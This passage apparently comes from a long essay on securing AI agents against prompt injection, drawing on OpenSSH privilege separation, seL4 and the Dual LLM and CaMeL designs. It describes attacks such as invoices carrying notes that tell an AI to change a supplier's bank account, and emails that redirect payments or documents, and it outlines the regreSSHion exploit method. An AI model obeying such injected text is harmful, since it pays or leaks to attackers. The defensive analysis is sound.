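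The checker had missed the error in the evening while looking at the same entry as the maker, but caught it the next morning because a record now showed the money that had actually moved. A fund administrator at one of the investment firms spotted the discrepancy in much the same way. The full repayment was surprising because Citibank's notice had mentioned only interest.

Revlon had sent Citibank the funds for the interest at 4:54 p.m., about an hour before the bank's payment went out. A simple program could have compared that sum with the total about to leave the bank and stopped the payment, which was more than a hundred times too large. The program would have needed no information about the three fields.

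### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

If two checkers each miss 5 percent of errors, and they fail independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of errors, or one in 400.

Now suppose that 30 percent of the errors that get past the first checker are of a kind that also misleads the second, such as a form that both misread. The second checker still misses 5 percent of the others. The share that both miss is then

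0.05 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.01675,

or about 1.7 percent. That is nearly seven times the figure for independent checkers, although each still does well on most errors.

If the same 30 percent would also mislead every additional checker, the bank cannot lower the miss rate below 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 percent by adding checkers, and a third checker already brings it close to that. If the checkers were independent, a third would lower the miss rate to about one in 8,000.

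Halving the second checker's own error rate, from 5 to 2.5 percent, reduces the joint misses from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Halving the overlap, from 30 to 15 percent, reduces them to about 1.0 percent. A second checker who works from different evidence therefore catches more errors here than a more careful one who works from the same screen.

These figures are illustrative and are based on the assumption that errors are accidental. An attacker who writes to an agent will look for any wording that misleads both checkers, so the average rate is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed.

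### When a second model approves

Since copies of one model share their weaknesses, a designer might choose a checker from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that this offers limited protection. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

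The 60 percent measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is a different quantity from the 30 percent in the calculation. It doesn't directly measure how often a checker misses a bad payment that another model has proposed. Both studies also predate the current models, but they give good reason to doubt that using a different brand of model makes a check independent.

Models that communicate can also reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them separately, and the result looks like a consensus. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists this "conformity bias" among six ways groups of agents fail. The Citibank emails followed this pattern, with each sender assuring the next person that the principal was going to the right place.

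The designer has more control over what the checker reads than over how it processes that input. If the checker reads the original email, it is exposed to the same hidden instructions as the agent that proposed the payment. It is much harder for the sender to influence a checker that sees only the owner's request and the proposed action, as in Chrome's browsing agent. Such a checker can detect that deleting mail has nothing to do with paying an invoice, but it may be unable to verify the account number. For that, it needs a supplier list that the sender cannot change.

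### Splitting preparation from validation

Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of its guidance for companies adopting AI, recommends using more than one agent when work crosses a security or compliance boundary. It gives the example of financial services, which often require one agent to prepare a transaction and another to validate it. Separate agents also limit the damage from a breach, because each holds only some of the permissions.

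The guidance also advises companies to begin with one agent, since a single agent can often switch between planning, reviewing and executing under different prompts and tool permissions. More agents mean more delay, more credentials to manage and more data transfers. This is sensible advice for organising work, but switching roles gives little protection against prompt injection if the injected text stays in the context. An agent that has read a malicious invoice as the planner still has it in its context when it becomes the reviewer.

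Kovrr, a company that sells risk-management software, argues in its blog post *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) that dividing duties among separate agents may not keep those duties separate. "Segregation of duties works because a human cannot approve their own request," Kovrr writes, whereas agents can do so by routing requests through each other. In its example, one agent is allowed to draft a payment instruction, another to validate the formatting, and a third to submit validated instructions. Each permission looks modest in a review, but together they let the chain pay anyone, a power nobody decided to grant.

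The objection is right about the chain, but the contrast with people is overstated. A clerk with two user accounts can do the same, which is the problem Clark and Wilson faced. The weakness in Kovrr's example is that none of the three agents is responsible for deciding whether the company owes the money, so a correctly formatted false invoice would pass through all of them.

Kovrr recommends putting agents that propose actions and agents that approve them in different trust tiers, with no way for a proposer to delegate to an approver. This stops an agent from arranging its own approval through an intermediary. The approver still has to receive the proposal, so the proposer should be able to submit a request in a fixed form but have no say in who reviews it, what instructions the reviewer follows or what the reviewer decides. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close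 the gap* similarly advises companies to assess the combined actions of several agents across the full transaction chain.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) provides some experimental support for dividing the work this way. When Jing put a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between an agent and the operating system, attack success fell from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. However, the operating-system sandbox accounted for much of the final drop, and the system refused 11.1 percent of benign tasks.

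### When a person approves

A person doesn't share a model's particular weaknesses and can recognise that a payment makes no sense for the business. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI recommends letting routine invoices through and sending new commitments like this one to an independent approver.

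The difficulty is that people approve almost everything. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The share of harmful requests that people approve matters more, and the overall rate doesn't measure it. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who approves them all without reading will be right 99.9 percent of the time and will rarely get any sign that they should slow down.

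Attention to repeated warnings seems to fade quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) recorded people's brain activity while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second viewing and fell further with each repetition. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. An agent that asks for permission fifty times a day creates the same conditions, although the experiment tested ordinary security warnings, and a drop in visual processing isn't the same as a wrong decision.

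Asking for approval less often should therefore help, provided the remaining requests are the ones that matter. OpenAI suggests identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before it needs another independent decision. For the email assistant, that might be paying a new account or permanently deleting mail, while sorting messages into folders could go ahead without approval. But approval covers only the action the person sees. OpenAI points out that checking outgoing messages doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

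The request also has to include the details the approver needs to check. Citibank's last warning was worded so that "yes" was the expected answer, and it left out the amount, which would have changed that answer. A prompt for permission to use the payment tool has the same fault, so the owner should see the exact payee and amount.

The source of those details also matters. If the agent has read a fraudulent invoice, its explanation of the payment may repeat the fraudster's story, and an owner who relies on it is in the same position as the manager in Delaware. Ordinary software can instead show the proposed payment beside the original order and the account number already on file, so the owner can compare it with records the sender did not write.

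## OpenSSH: a login server split into two processes

A second approver helps only if that person or program can recognise a bad action. Software engineers also use *privilege separation*, which requires less judgement. It splits a program into a part that handles outside input and a part that holds the powers, so the part exposed to outsiders has almost no power to misuse. OpenSSH, the free software many administrators use to log in to Unix and Linux servers over the internet, has worked this way for more than twenty years.

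### Why a login server needs full powers

A login server has to accept data from anyone who connects, because it cannot know who they are until they log in. It also needs the powers of root, the Unix account that can control every process on the machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) explains that the server uses these powers to check passwords against a protected database, prove its own identity with a private key, open a terminal for the user and start a process under the user's account. The server cannot give up root after the login, because some of these tasks recur when the two sides renew their encryption keys during the session.

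In earlier versions, one process per connection did all of this as superuser. OpenSSH is written in C, where a mistake in handling a malformed message can let the sender overwrite the program's memory and run their own code. One such mistake in the code that read network messages could therefore give a stranger control of the whole machine. The undivided email assistant has the same weakness, but an attacker needs only a persuasive sentence to exploit it.

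A sandbox around the whole server would not help much. It would have to permit everything the server does for legitimate users, and it could not detect whether a login had succeeded, because only the server program tracks that.

### A monitor that answers a short list of requests

Provos and colleagues split the server process in two. One process, the monitor, keeps the superuser's powers, while the other handles all the network data. Before login, this second process runs under an otherwise unused user ID and can access only an empty directory, where it cannot create files. For anything that needs more power, it sends the monitor a request consisting of a length, a number for the request type, and the data.

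The monitor looks up each request in a fixed table. These are the main entries for the period before login:

| Request | When the monitor accepts it | How often | What the exposed process gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose numbers for the key exchange | At the start | Once | Suitable numbers from a protected file |
| Sign the key exchange | At the start | Once | A signature |
| Look up a username | After the key exchange | Once | Whether that user may log in |
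| Check a password | After the username | Repeatedly | Yes or no |
| Check whether a public key is acceptable | After the username | Repeatedly | Yes or no |
| Verify a signature made with that key | After the username | Repeatedly | Yes or no |

If the exposed process sends a request that the table does not allow at that point, the monitor shuts down, so an attacker who has taken over the exposed process cannot keep trying forbidden requests on the same connection. The monitor also checks independently whether a login has succeeded, so the attacker gains nothing by falsely reporting success.

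The signing request shows how a process can use a secret without holding it. The server proves its identity by signing a digest of the values the two sides have exchanged. The exposed process sends the digest to the monitor and receives the signature, but never the private key. A hijacked process could request a signature on the wrong digest, but only once before login. If the process held the key, an attacker could steal it and impersonate the server for as long as the key remained in use.

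After login, the user needs a process that runs under their own account. An ordinary Unix process cannot switch to another account, so the exposed process hands its encryption keys, message counters and other state to the monitor and exits. The monitor then starts a new process with the user's powers. The new process unpacks most of this state itself, which keeps malformed data from corrupting the monitor. When the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and gives the process a handle for that terminal alone, much like the tokens Hardy wanted in place of file names.

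### What the split cost and what it contained

To split OpenSSH, Provos and colleagues changed only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines, often just to redirect a function call to the monitor, and added about 3,000 new ones. Afterwards, about 75 percent of OpenSSH's own code ran without special privileges, or 67.7 percent counting outside libraries for encryption and compression. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and file transfers slowed just as little, because large amounts of data never pass between the two processes.

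If programming errors are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of new ones should no longer give an attacker extra powers. Provos and colleagues also examined five actual flaws, which are better evidence than this estimate. Three could have let a stranger become superuser without logging in, and two could have let an ordinary user become superuser. In each case, the split would have denied the attacker those powers. One flaw was in an outside compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Some were unknown when the team built the monitor, so the team could not have designed it around them.

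An attacker can still use a hijacked process to exhaust the machine's resources, or to connect to nearby computers that trust the server because of its network address. The attacker can also send the monitor malformed requests to try to find a bug in it. The split therefore makes the monitor and its request table the most important code to get right.

### regreSSHion: a flaw on the privileged side

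*regreSSHion* (July 2024), by the security company Qualys, describes an error that the split could not contain. The error was in OpenSSH's privileged code and let a stranger become superuser on common Linux systems. OpenSSH had fixed the same error in 2006, but a developer accidentally removed the fix in October 2020 while revising the logging code.

The server normally gives a client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts the program to run timer code. On the affected systems, this code used memory functions that are unsafe if the interruption comes while the program is allocating memory. Qualys sent the server a public key but held back the last byte until just before the deadline, so the timer would go off while the server was processing the key. Getting the timing right took about 10,000 tries on average, or three to four hours at 100 connections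 every two minutes. Qualys also had to guess a memory address and was right only half the time, so gaining full control took six to eight hours. Qualys did this on 32-bit virtual machines and had not finished an attack on 64-bit systems, which are harder to attack.

The attack also shows that a legitimate request over the channel can carry a stranger's data into privileged code. OpenSSH's exposed process passes a client's public key to the monitor because the monitor has to decide whether that key permits a login.

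OpenSSH's developers had begun to divide the server further before Qualys published the flaw. Damien Miller's *Splitting sshd* (2024), an announcement from about six weeks earlier, describes a long-term aim of putting all the privileged code in a separate program. Until then, the processes had run the same program, and a new process could start with a copy of its parent's memory. OpenSSH's *release 9.8*, which also fixed regreSSHion, separated the part that waits for connections from the part that handles each one. The waiting part no longer needs to understand the SSH protocol, and the developers removed the remaining support for turning privilege separation off, according to Alpine Linux's *Restart required for sshd after update to 9.8_p1 on edge* (2024). In 2025, OpenSSH's *release 10.0* moved the login code into its own program, with memory entirely separate from that of the code for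 the rest of the connection.

The developers have also kept tightening the boundary between the processes. Before OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026), a Linux server that failed to switch on its sandbox logged the error and kept running. The server now stops instead, and the processes check the state they pass to each other more strictly. The next version, OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026), checks that a client's key is of a permitted type before parsing it, so the server processes less of the client's data before login.

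### Bernstein's objection: less privilege is not less trusted code

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote the mail server qmail, came to think that much of this kind of work was wasted. He had divided qmail among several accounts with limited powers. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to find a security hole in it, and ten years later nobody had found one. But Bernstein credits this record to qmail having very few bugs, and writes that limiting privileges "didn't help at all" (*Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, 2007).

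Bernstein's argument depends on defining *trusted code* as code whose bugs could violate the user's security requirements. One part of qmail sent outgoing mail from an account with few powers. An attacker who took it over could not control the machine but could steal or alter everyone's outgoing mail. Users would still consider that a disaster, so the code was trusted and its bugs needed fixing. He makes the same point about a helper program that looked up internet addresses for the Netscape browser. Other researchers had stopped it from reading the disk, but an attacker who controlled it could still send users to the wrong websites and steal their connections.

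Bernstein contrasts these with a program that converts a compressed image into a bitmap. Suppose the program can only read that image, write the bitmap and use a limited amount of memory. Even an attacker who took it over completely with a malicious image could only choose which picture came out, which they could have done anyway by sending a different image. Bugs in the converter therefore don't matter for security. He regretted not having isolated any of qmail's code in this way.

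He is right that removing some powers does not make a component safe. An email assistant without a payment tool can still delete the owner's mail. But OpenSSH does better on his test than qmail does. OpenSSH starts a new exposed process for each connection, so a stranger who takes one over before login controls only the process handling their own connection. They gain little beyond the signature and the network access. The part of qmail that sent mail handled messages from many people, so an attacker who took it over could harm the others.

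Limiting the damage is also useful when bugs remain. In 2020 Qualys showed that a flaw first reported in 2005 let a remote attacker run commands on a standard Debian installation of qmail as almost any user, though not as root. According to Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts, not qmail. qmail delivers each message under the recipient's account, which probably helped prevent the attacker from gaining root access. Relying on software to be free of bugs may also be getting riskier. OpenSSH reported in August 2026 that AI tools were finding security bugs which other researchers then found independently, and concluded that attackers could probably find them too.

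Developers cannot follow Bernstein's alternative of eliminating the bugs when the problem is a language model's tendency to follow injected text. They can reduce the tendency, but they cannot find a faulty line and correct it. His image converter is a better guide for agents. A reader that handles many emails in one context resembles qmail's mail sender, since one message can corrupt the reports on the rest. If the reader starts each email with a fresh context and has no other powers, an attacker can falsify only the report on their own message.

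### Why an agent's requests are harder to list

The closest equivalent of OpenSSH's split in agent systems is the Dual LLM pattern, in which the planner never reads untrusted text. Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker could gain complete control of the exposed process, and the same assumption applies to any model that reads untrusted text.

The request table is harder to copy in an agent system. A login server needs only a few privileged operations, the protocol fixes their order, and the monitor can usually check a request against its own records. For example, it can check a password itself instead of relying on the exposed process. An agent that pays invoices can come close to this design with a request such as "pay the supplier for order 2207".

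A general email assistant has no such short list. Its owner might want it to reply to a landlord one day and forward a contract or cancel a subscription the next, so the designer has to allow broad requests such as "send this text to this address". If only the monitor held the mail password, as only OpenSSH's monitor holds the private key, an injection could not steal it. But the injection could still get a harmful message sent, because the monitor has no record of which messages the owner would want. A narrower table of allowed requests would prevent more of these attacks, but the assistant could then do fewer of the jobs its owner wants done.

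### Local agents with no internal boundary

Many popular agents still lack even the basic split. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that run on a user's own computer, such as OpenClaw and Nanobot. These programs build the prompt, interpret the model's output, load add-ons and run commands, and every stage has the same powers as the whole agent. The paper found "no internal privilege boundary" that would contain a fault in one stage. It collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone. OpenSSH had a similar weakness before its split, when an error in reading a message could directly give an attacker control of the machine.

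In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, Nanobot and two agents that put more emphasis on security, IronClaw and NemoClaw. All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one model context and ran the code that controlled file access with the same privileges as the code that processed input. The researchers tried 16 attacks, delivered either through a malicious add-on or by another person who could message the agent. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot. Every agent let one user extract another user's session data and could be made to message outsiders.

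These counts give only a rough ranking, because an attack counted as successful if it worked once in three tries, and some attacks did not apply to IronClaw, which has fewer features. NemoClaw runs a whole OpenClaw agent inside a container that serves as an outer sandbox. This blocked four of the five attacks on the surrounding system, including attempts to steal credentials and overwrite the agent's code. But all five attacks that crossed between users, add-ons or the agent's memory still worked, because these were all inside the same container.

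### Enforcing an agent's permissions with seL4

A stronger boundary is technically possible. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran agents on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Machine-checked proofs show that seL4 keeps programs isolated from each other in certain configurations. Each agent and tool ran in its own compartment. An agent could call a function only if it held an unforgeable token for that function, and the kernel blocked every other call regardless of the model's output.

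Alhindi tested this on the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo, with 37 user tasks and 249 attack cases, each run three times. The model was gpt-4o-mini, which is now old. The test compared an agent that had access to every function with one that had access only to the functions the user's task required.

| Result on AgentDojo | Agent holds every function | Agent holds only the task's functions |
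|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |

The security gain is large. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that the manipulated model made to functions it had no permission to use. The ten-point drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. Some loss is plausible because the model still saw every function listed and sometimes tried one the kernel refused.

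The 7 percent figure also depends on how well the injected text worked on this particular model. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed, so better wording could not have made the attacks more successful. When the script had access to every function, 248 attacks succeeded. Restricting its permissions stopped 181 of them, or 73 percent. The other 67 needed only functions that the user's own task required.

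About half of the attacks that got past the restrictions with the real model used the function for sending money. The agent was allowed to use it to pay a bill, and the attack changed the recipient. The kernel checks whether an agent may use the function but not whom the agent pays. The permissions were also a best case, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's own solution to each task. A designer who had to set them before knowing the task would probably grant more.

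This part of the experiment tests least privilege, since a single agent still reads the untrusted text and can make payments. Alhindi also built a team of five agents that divided the duties of an accounts department. One agent could only read supplier email, another approved payments and a third made them. A coordinating agent could change suppliers' bank details. Alhindi then sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's account.

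In 23 of 40 runs, the email agent and the invoice-checking agent passed the note along to the coordinator, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the new account, because the team had approved each invoice with the old details before the change, but the next payment would have gone there. The kernel worked correctly throughout, since the design allowed these agents to send each other text.

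Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser that contained no model and passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached none of the agents and no account changed. The parser was enough because the team needed only those four facts from each email. It could not have summarised a customer's complaint, because that requires a model to read what the customer wrote.

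## Dual LLM and CaMeL: a planner that never reads untrusted text

An email assistant has to summarise free text, which a parser like Alhindi's cannot do. The Dual LLM pattern lets one model read the email but keeps the email's text and that model's output out of the planner's context.

Willison proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023). The planner (the "privileged LLM") has access to the tools, while the reader (the "quarantined LLM") has none. An ordinary program, the controller, connects the two. It runs the tools, passes text to the reader and stores every result under a name, so that the planner sees only the names.

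### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise the latest email and send the summary to the project lead named in that email. The email is from a supplier, reports a late delivery and gives the address of Priya, the project lead.

1. The planner requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `email` and tells the planner only that `email` is ready.
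2. The planner requests a summary of `email`. The controller replaces the name with the actual text, sends it to the reader and stores the answer as `summary`.
3. The planner requests the project lead's address from `email`. The reader finds it, and the controller stores it as `address`.
4. The planner requests a message to `address` with `summary` as its body. The controller fills in both values and sends the message.

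The email might also contain an order to forward all password resets to a stranger. The reader may obey, but it can only write text, so the order can affect only the summary. The planner chose its steps without reading the email, so the email cannot add a step.

In effect, the planner writes a new version of OpenSSH's request table for each task, before the reader opens anything from a stranger.

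Willison allows one exception to the rule that the planner sees only names. If the reader must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and show it to the planner. All other output stays hidden, even after several models have processed it, because a summary can still contain an injection.

Willison nevertheless called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that exposes the planner to untrusted text would waste the effort.

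### What an attacker can still choose

The third step is vulnerable if an attacker wrote the email, because the email can give the attacker's address as the project lead's. The reader can follow its instructions correctly and still return that address, and the controller then sends the summary to the attacker.

The harm in this case is small, because the attacker receives a summary of their own email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL, gives a more serious example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can replace the address to receive the document, or replace the name to have a different file sent. The assistant still performs exactly the steps the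 user wanted. Willison accepted this as a flaw in the original Dual LLM pattern in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

The Dual LLM pattern therefore protects the control flow but not the data flow, so an agent can keep to its plan and still pay the wrong person. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines control-flow integrity for agents as keeping to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, so an email can affect which planned steps run, but it cannot add new ones.

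### CaMeL: a program with labelled values

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", keeps the planner and the reader and adds protection for the data flow. The planner first writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the request about the late delivery, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this email", email)
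address = ask_reader("Find the project lead's address", email)
send_email(to=address, subject="Summary", body=summary)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program, calling the tools and the reader. It attaches tags to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). A value computed from other values inherits their tags. The variable `address` may hold an ordinary-looking email address, but the interpreter still treats it as text from whoever wrote the email.

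Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. No language model takes part in the decision, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

In Willison's explanation, the assistant may always fetch an email but may send one only to a trusted recipient. Under that policy, the first three lines of the program run normally. At the fourth, the interpreter finds that `address` came from an outsider's email and checks it against the owner's list of trusted addresses. Priya is on the list, so the summary is sent if the email is genuine. If the email gives the attacker's address, the interpreter stops the call, and the system can ask the owner whether to send the message anyway.

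The tag for permitted recipients guards against a different attack. In the example with Bob, an attacker might replace his address with that of someone else the user knows, such as a journalist. Even if the journalist is on the trusted list, a policy that checks the document's tag would stop the call because the tag doesn't list them as a permitted recipient.

Besides defending against attacks, the division can protect the owner's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the reader can be a small model on the owner's computer. The company that runs the larger planning model then sees the owner's requests but not their mail.

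### Results on AgentDojo

The first version of the CaMeL paper, in March 2025, reported that CaMeL solved 67 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. The revised version of June 2025 reported 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. The figures vary widely between models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o as 53.6 percent of tasks solved without an attack, 54.5 percent solved under attack, and no successful attacks. The median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an ordinary agent.

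Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce these results, and later tests by other groups found a higher cost. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran CaMeL with its policies switched on and GPT-4.1 as both planner and reader:

| AgentDojo setting | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Utility under attack, undefended | Utility under attack, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
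| Banking | 43.1% | 0% | 83.3% | 36.1% |
| Slack | 88.6% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| Travel | 21.4% | 0% | 67.9% | 33.6% |
| Workspace | 35.0% | 0% | 27.9% | 54.2% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack. In the workspace setting, it also completed almost twice as many tasks under attack as the undefended agent, probably because the injections often distracted the undefended agent. Without an attack, however, CaMeL completed an average of 38.0 percent of tasks across the four settings, compared with 82.7 percent for the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) similarly reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports a much smaller drop in completed tasks than the reruns do. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap, since both reruns used different models or adapted code, and CaMeL is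 sensitive to how well the tools are documented.

This sensitivity follows from the design. An ordinary agent reads a tool's result before deciding how to use it. CaMeL's planner has to write code for a result it never receives, so it must be told in advance whether the tool returns a list, a date or a paragraph. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of every tool's output, as CaMeL's original developers had done, before the system performed reasonably well.

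Stronger models seem to do better at planning without seeing untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. They turned off the policies, so the experiment measured only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

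CaMeL's benefit has become harder to measure on the strongest models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, although these were stock attacks.

Nasr and colleagues did not try their tailored attacks on any design of this type. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. They had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, telling it only whether earlier versions had worked. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. The attacker was weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues assumed, because it did not know which defence it faced. Still, the result fits the design, since rewording an injection does little good if the planner never reads it.

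### Tasks whose next step is in the email

Some requests leave too much open for any planner to write the program in advance. Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they leave to outside content:

| Kind of request | Example from AgentDojo | What CaMeL's planner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to one given in the request | Write the complete call |
| Details left open | Pay the bill in a certain file | Write the call and have the reader fill in the amount and payee |
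| Action left open | Do all the tasks on the to-do list at a certain web address | Fetch the list, but not plan the tasks on it |

The request "Do what this email asks" belongs in the last row. The sender might be asking for a document, a meeting or a payment, and the planner cannot choose the right action in advance because it never reads the email. An ordinary agent would read the email and then choose its next action. CaMeL's planner can at best have the reader summarise the email for the owner.

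These requests, which CaMeL does not handle, are also the easiest to attack. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, Ma and colleagues' stock attacks succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user had left the action open, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the other two kinds of request. The user has told the agent to follow a stranger's text, so a malicious item on the to-do list looks like a genuine one.

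How much this matters depends on how common such tasks are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a new plan partway through. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all need one, set in online shopping, GitHub and daily life. In a typical task, the agent has to follow an instruction on the checkout page to log in before it can finish a purchase. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison. Without a defense, three of those models completed between 52 and 60 percent of the tasks, and the fourth completed 10 percent.

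The zero is expected, since the benchmark includes only tasks of this kind. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also found that CaMeL's planner could not turn the tasks in these three settings into complete plans. An assistant's real workload probably falls between the two benchmarks in difficulty. Browsing is likely to be closer to the harder one, because the plans for operating a computer in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo.

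The six tasks explain only a small part of CaMeL's failures in the reruns, where it failed about 60 or more of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. For many of the others, a careful enough programmer could have written a plan that worked, but the model didn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures in their own tests to committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In other runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The program carried on because the planner had written it before the substitution happened. Better models can anticipate more of these problems, but not an arbitrary instruction in an email.

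A designer can recover some of the lost tasks by listing the likely cases. The reader classifies the email as a request for a document, a meeting or something else, and the planner writes a branch for each. This works for routine mail, although an attacker can write an email to trigger a particular branch. For other mail, the owner can read the email and give the assistant a new, specific request. This is safe for the planner if the owner doesn't paste the email into the request, but the owner ends up doing much of the assistant's job.

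### Other designs that plan first

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat CaMeL as one of several patterns that restrict what untrusted text can do. The simplest, the action selector, turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never shows the model the result. A customer-service chatbot built this way might be able to send a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings, but it cannot do anything else, such as summarise an email.

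Their plan-then-execute pattern, used in the earlier example of the schedule sent to the boss, is more flexible. It does not track which values came from strangers, but it is easier to build than CaMeL and may be enough when the plan already fixes the recipient and a false message would do little harm.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the agent much as Willison does. A trusted component receives an identifier in place of any untrusted data, while an untrusted component with restricted powers processes the data itself. The system builds on agents that choose one action at a time, unlike CaMeL, whose planner writes a complete program before anything runs. The system also checks for untrusted data flowing into sensitive operations.

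Kim and colleagues also distinguish hidden commands from a subtler danger. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a fake one that installs malware. The guide doesn't need to override the user's request, because the user already asked the agent to follow the guide it finds. With their system, the rate at which agents did useful work while resisting attacks on AgentDojo, averaged over several models, rose from 27.8 to 55.7 percent. No attack succeeded, but agents still fell short by this combined measure on more than 40 percent of tasks.

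### Who writes the policies, and how often the owner must decide

CaMeL's protection for values depends on the quality of its policies, which users have to write and keep up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this requirement among the system's limitations. Willison doubts that most people could meet it, and admits that he struggles with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service even after two decades of work in application security. Well-chosen default policies would help, and a company could write them once for all its staff.

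Even an expert would find some of the policy choices awkward. An example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted data. This stops an attacker from redirecting a payment or inflating a bill, but it also stops the assistant from paying genuine bills that arrive by email, because the tags record where a value came from and not whether it is correct. A company can compare the invoice with a purchase order, as in Clark and Wilson's scheme, but a private person with an electricity bill usually has no second record. In that case, the policy must either allow payment based on the bill alone or require the assistant to ask the user.

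The policies also apply to only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that they cannot easily express a rule about the whole task, such as that the agent must close every support ticket it opens. The system also detects a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, perhaps after an hour of useful work. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks some rules against the entire program before it starts and gives the planner feedback on what to repair. The planner can read this feedback safely because the program contains no untrusted text.

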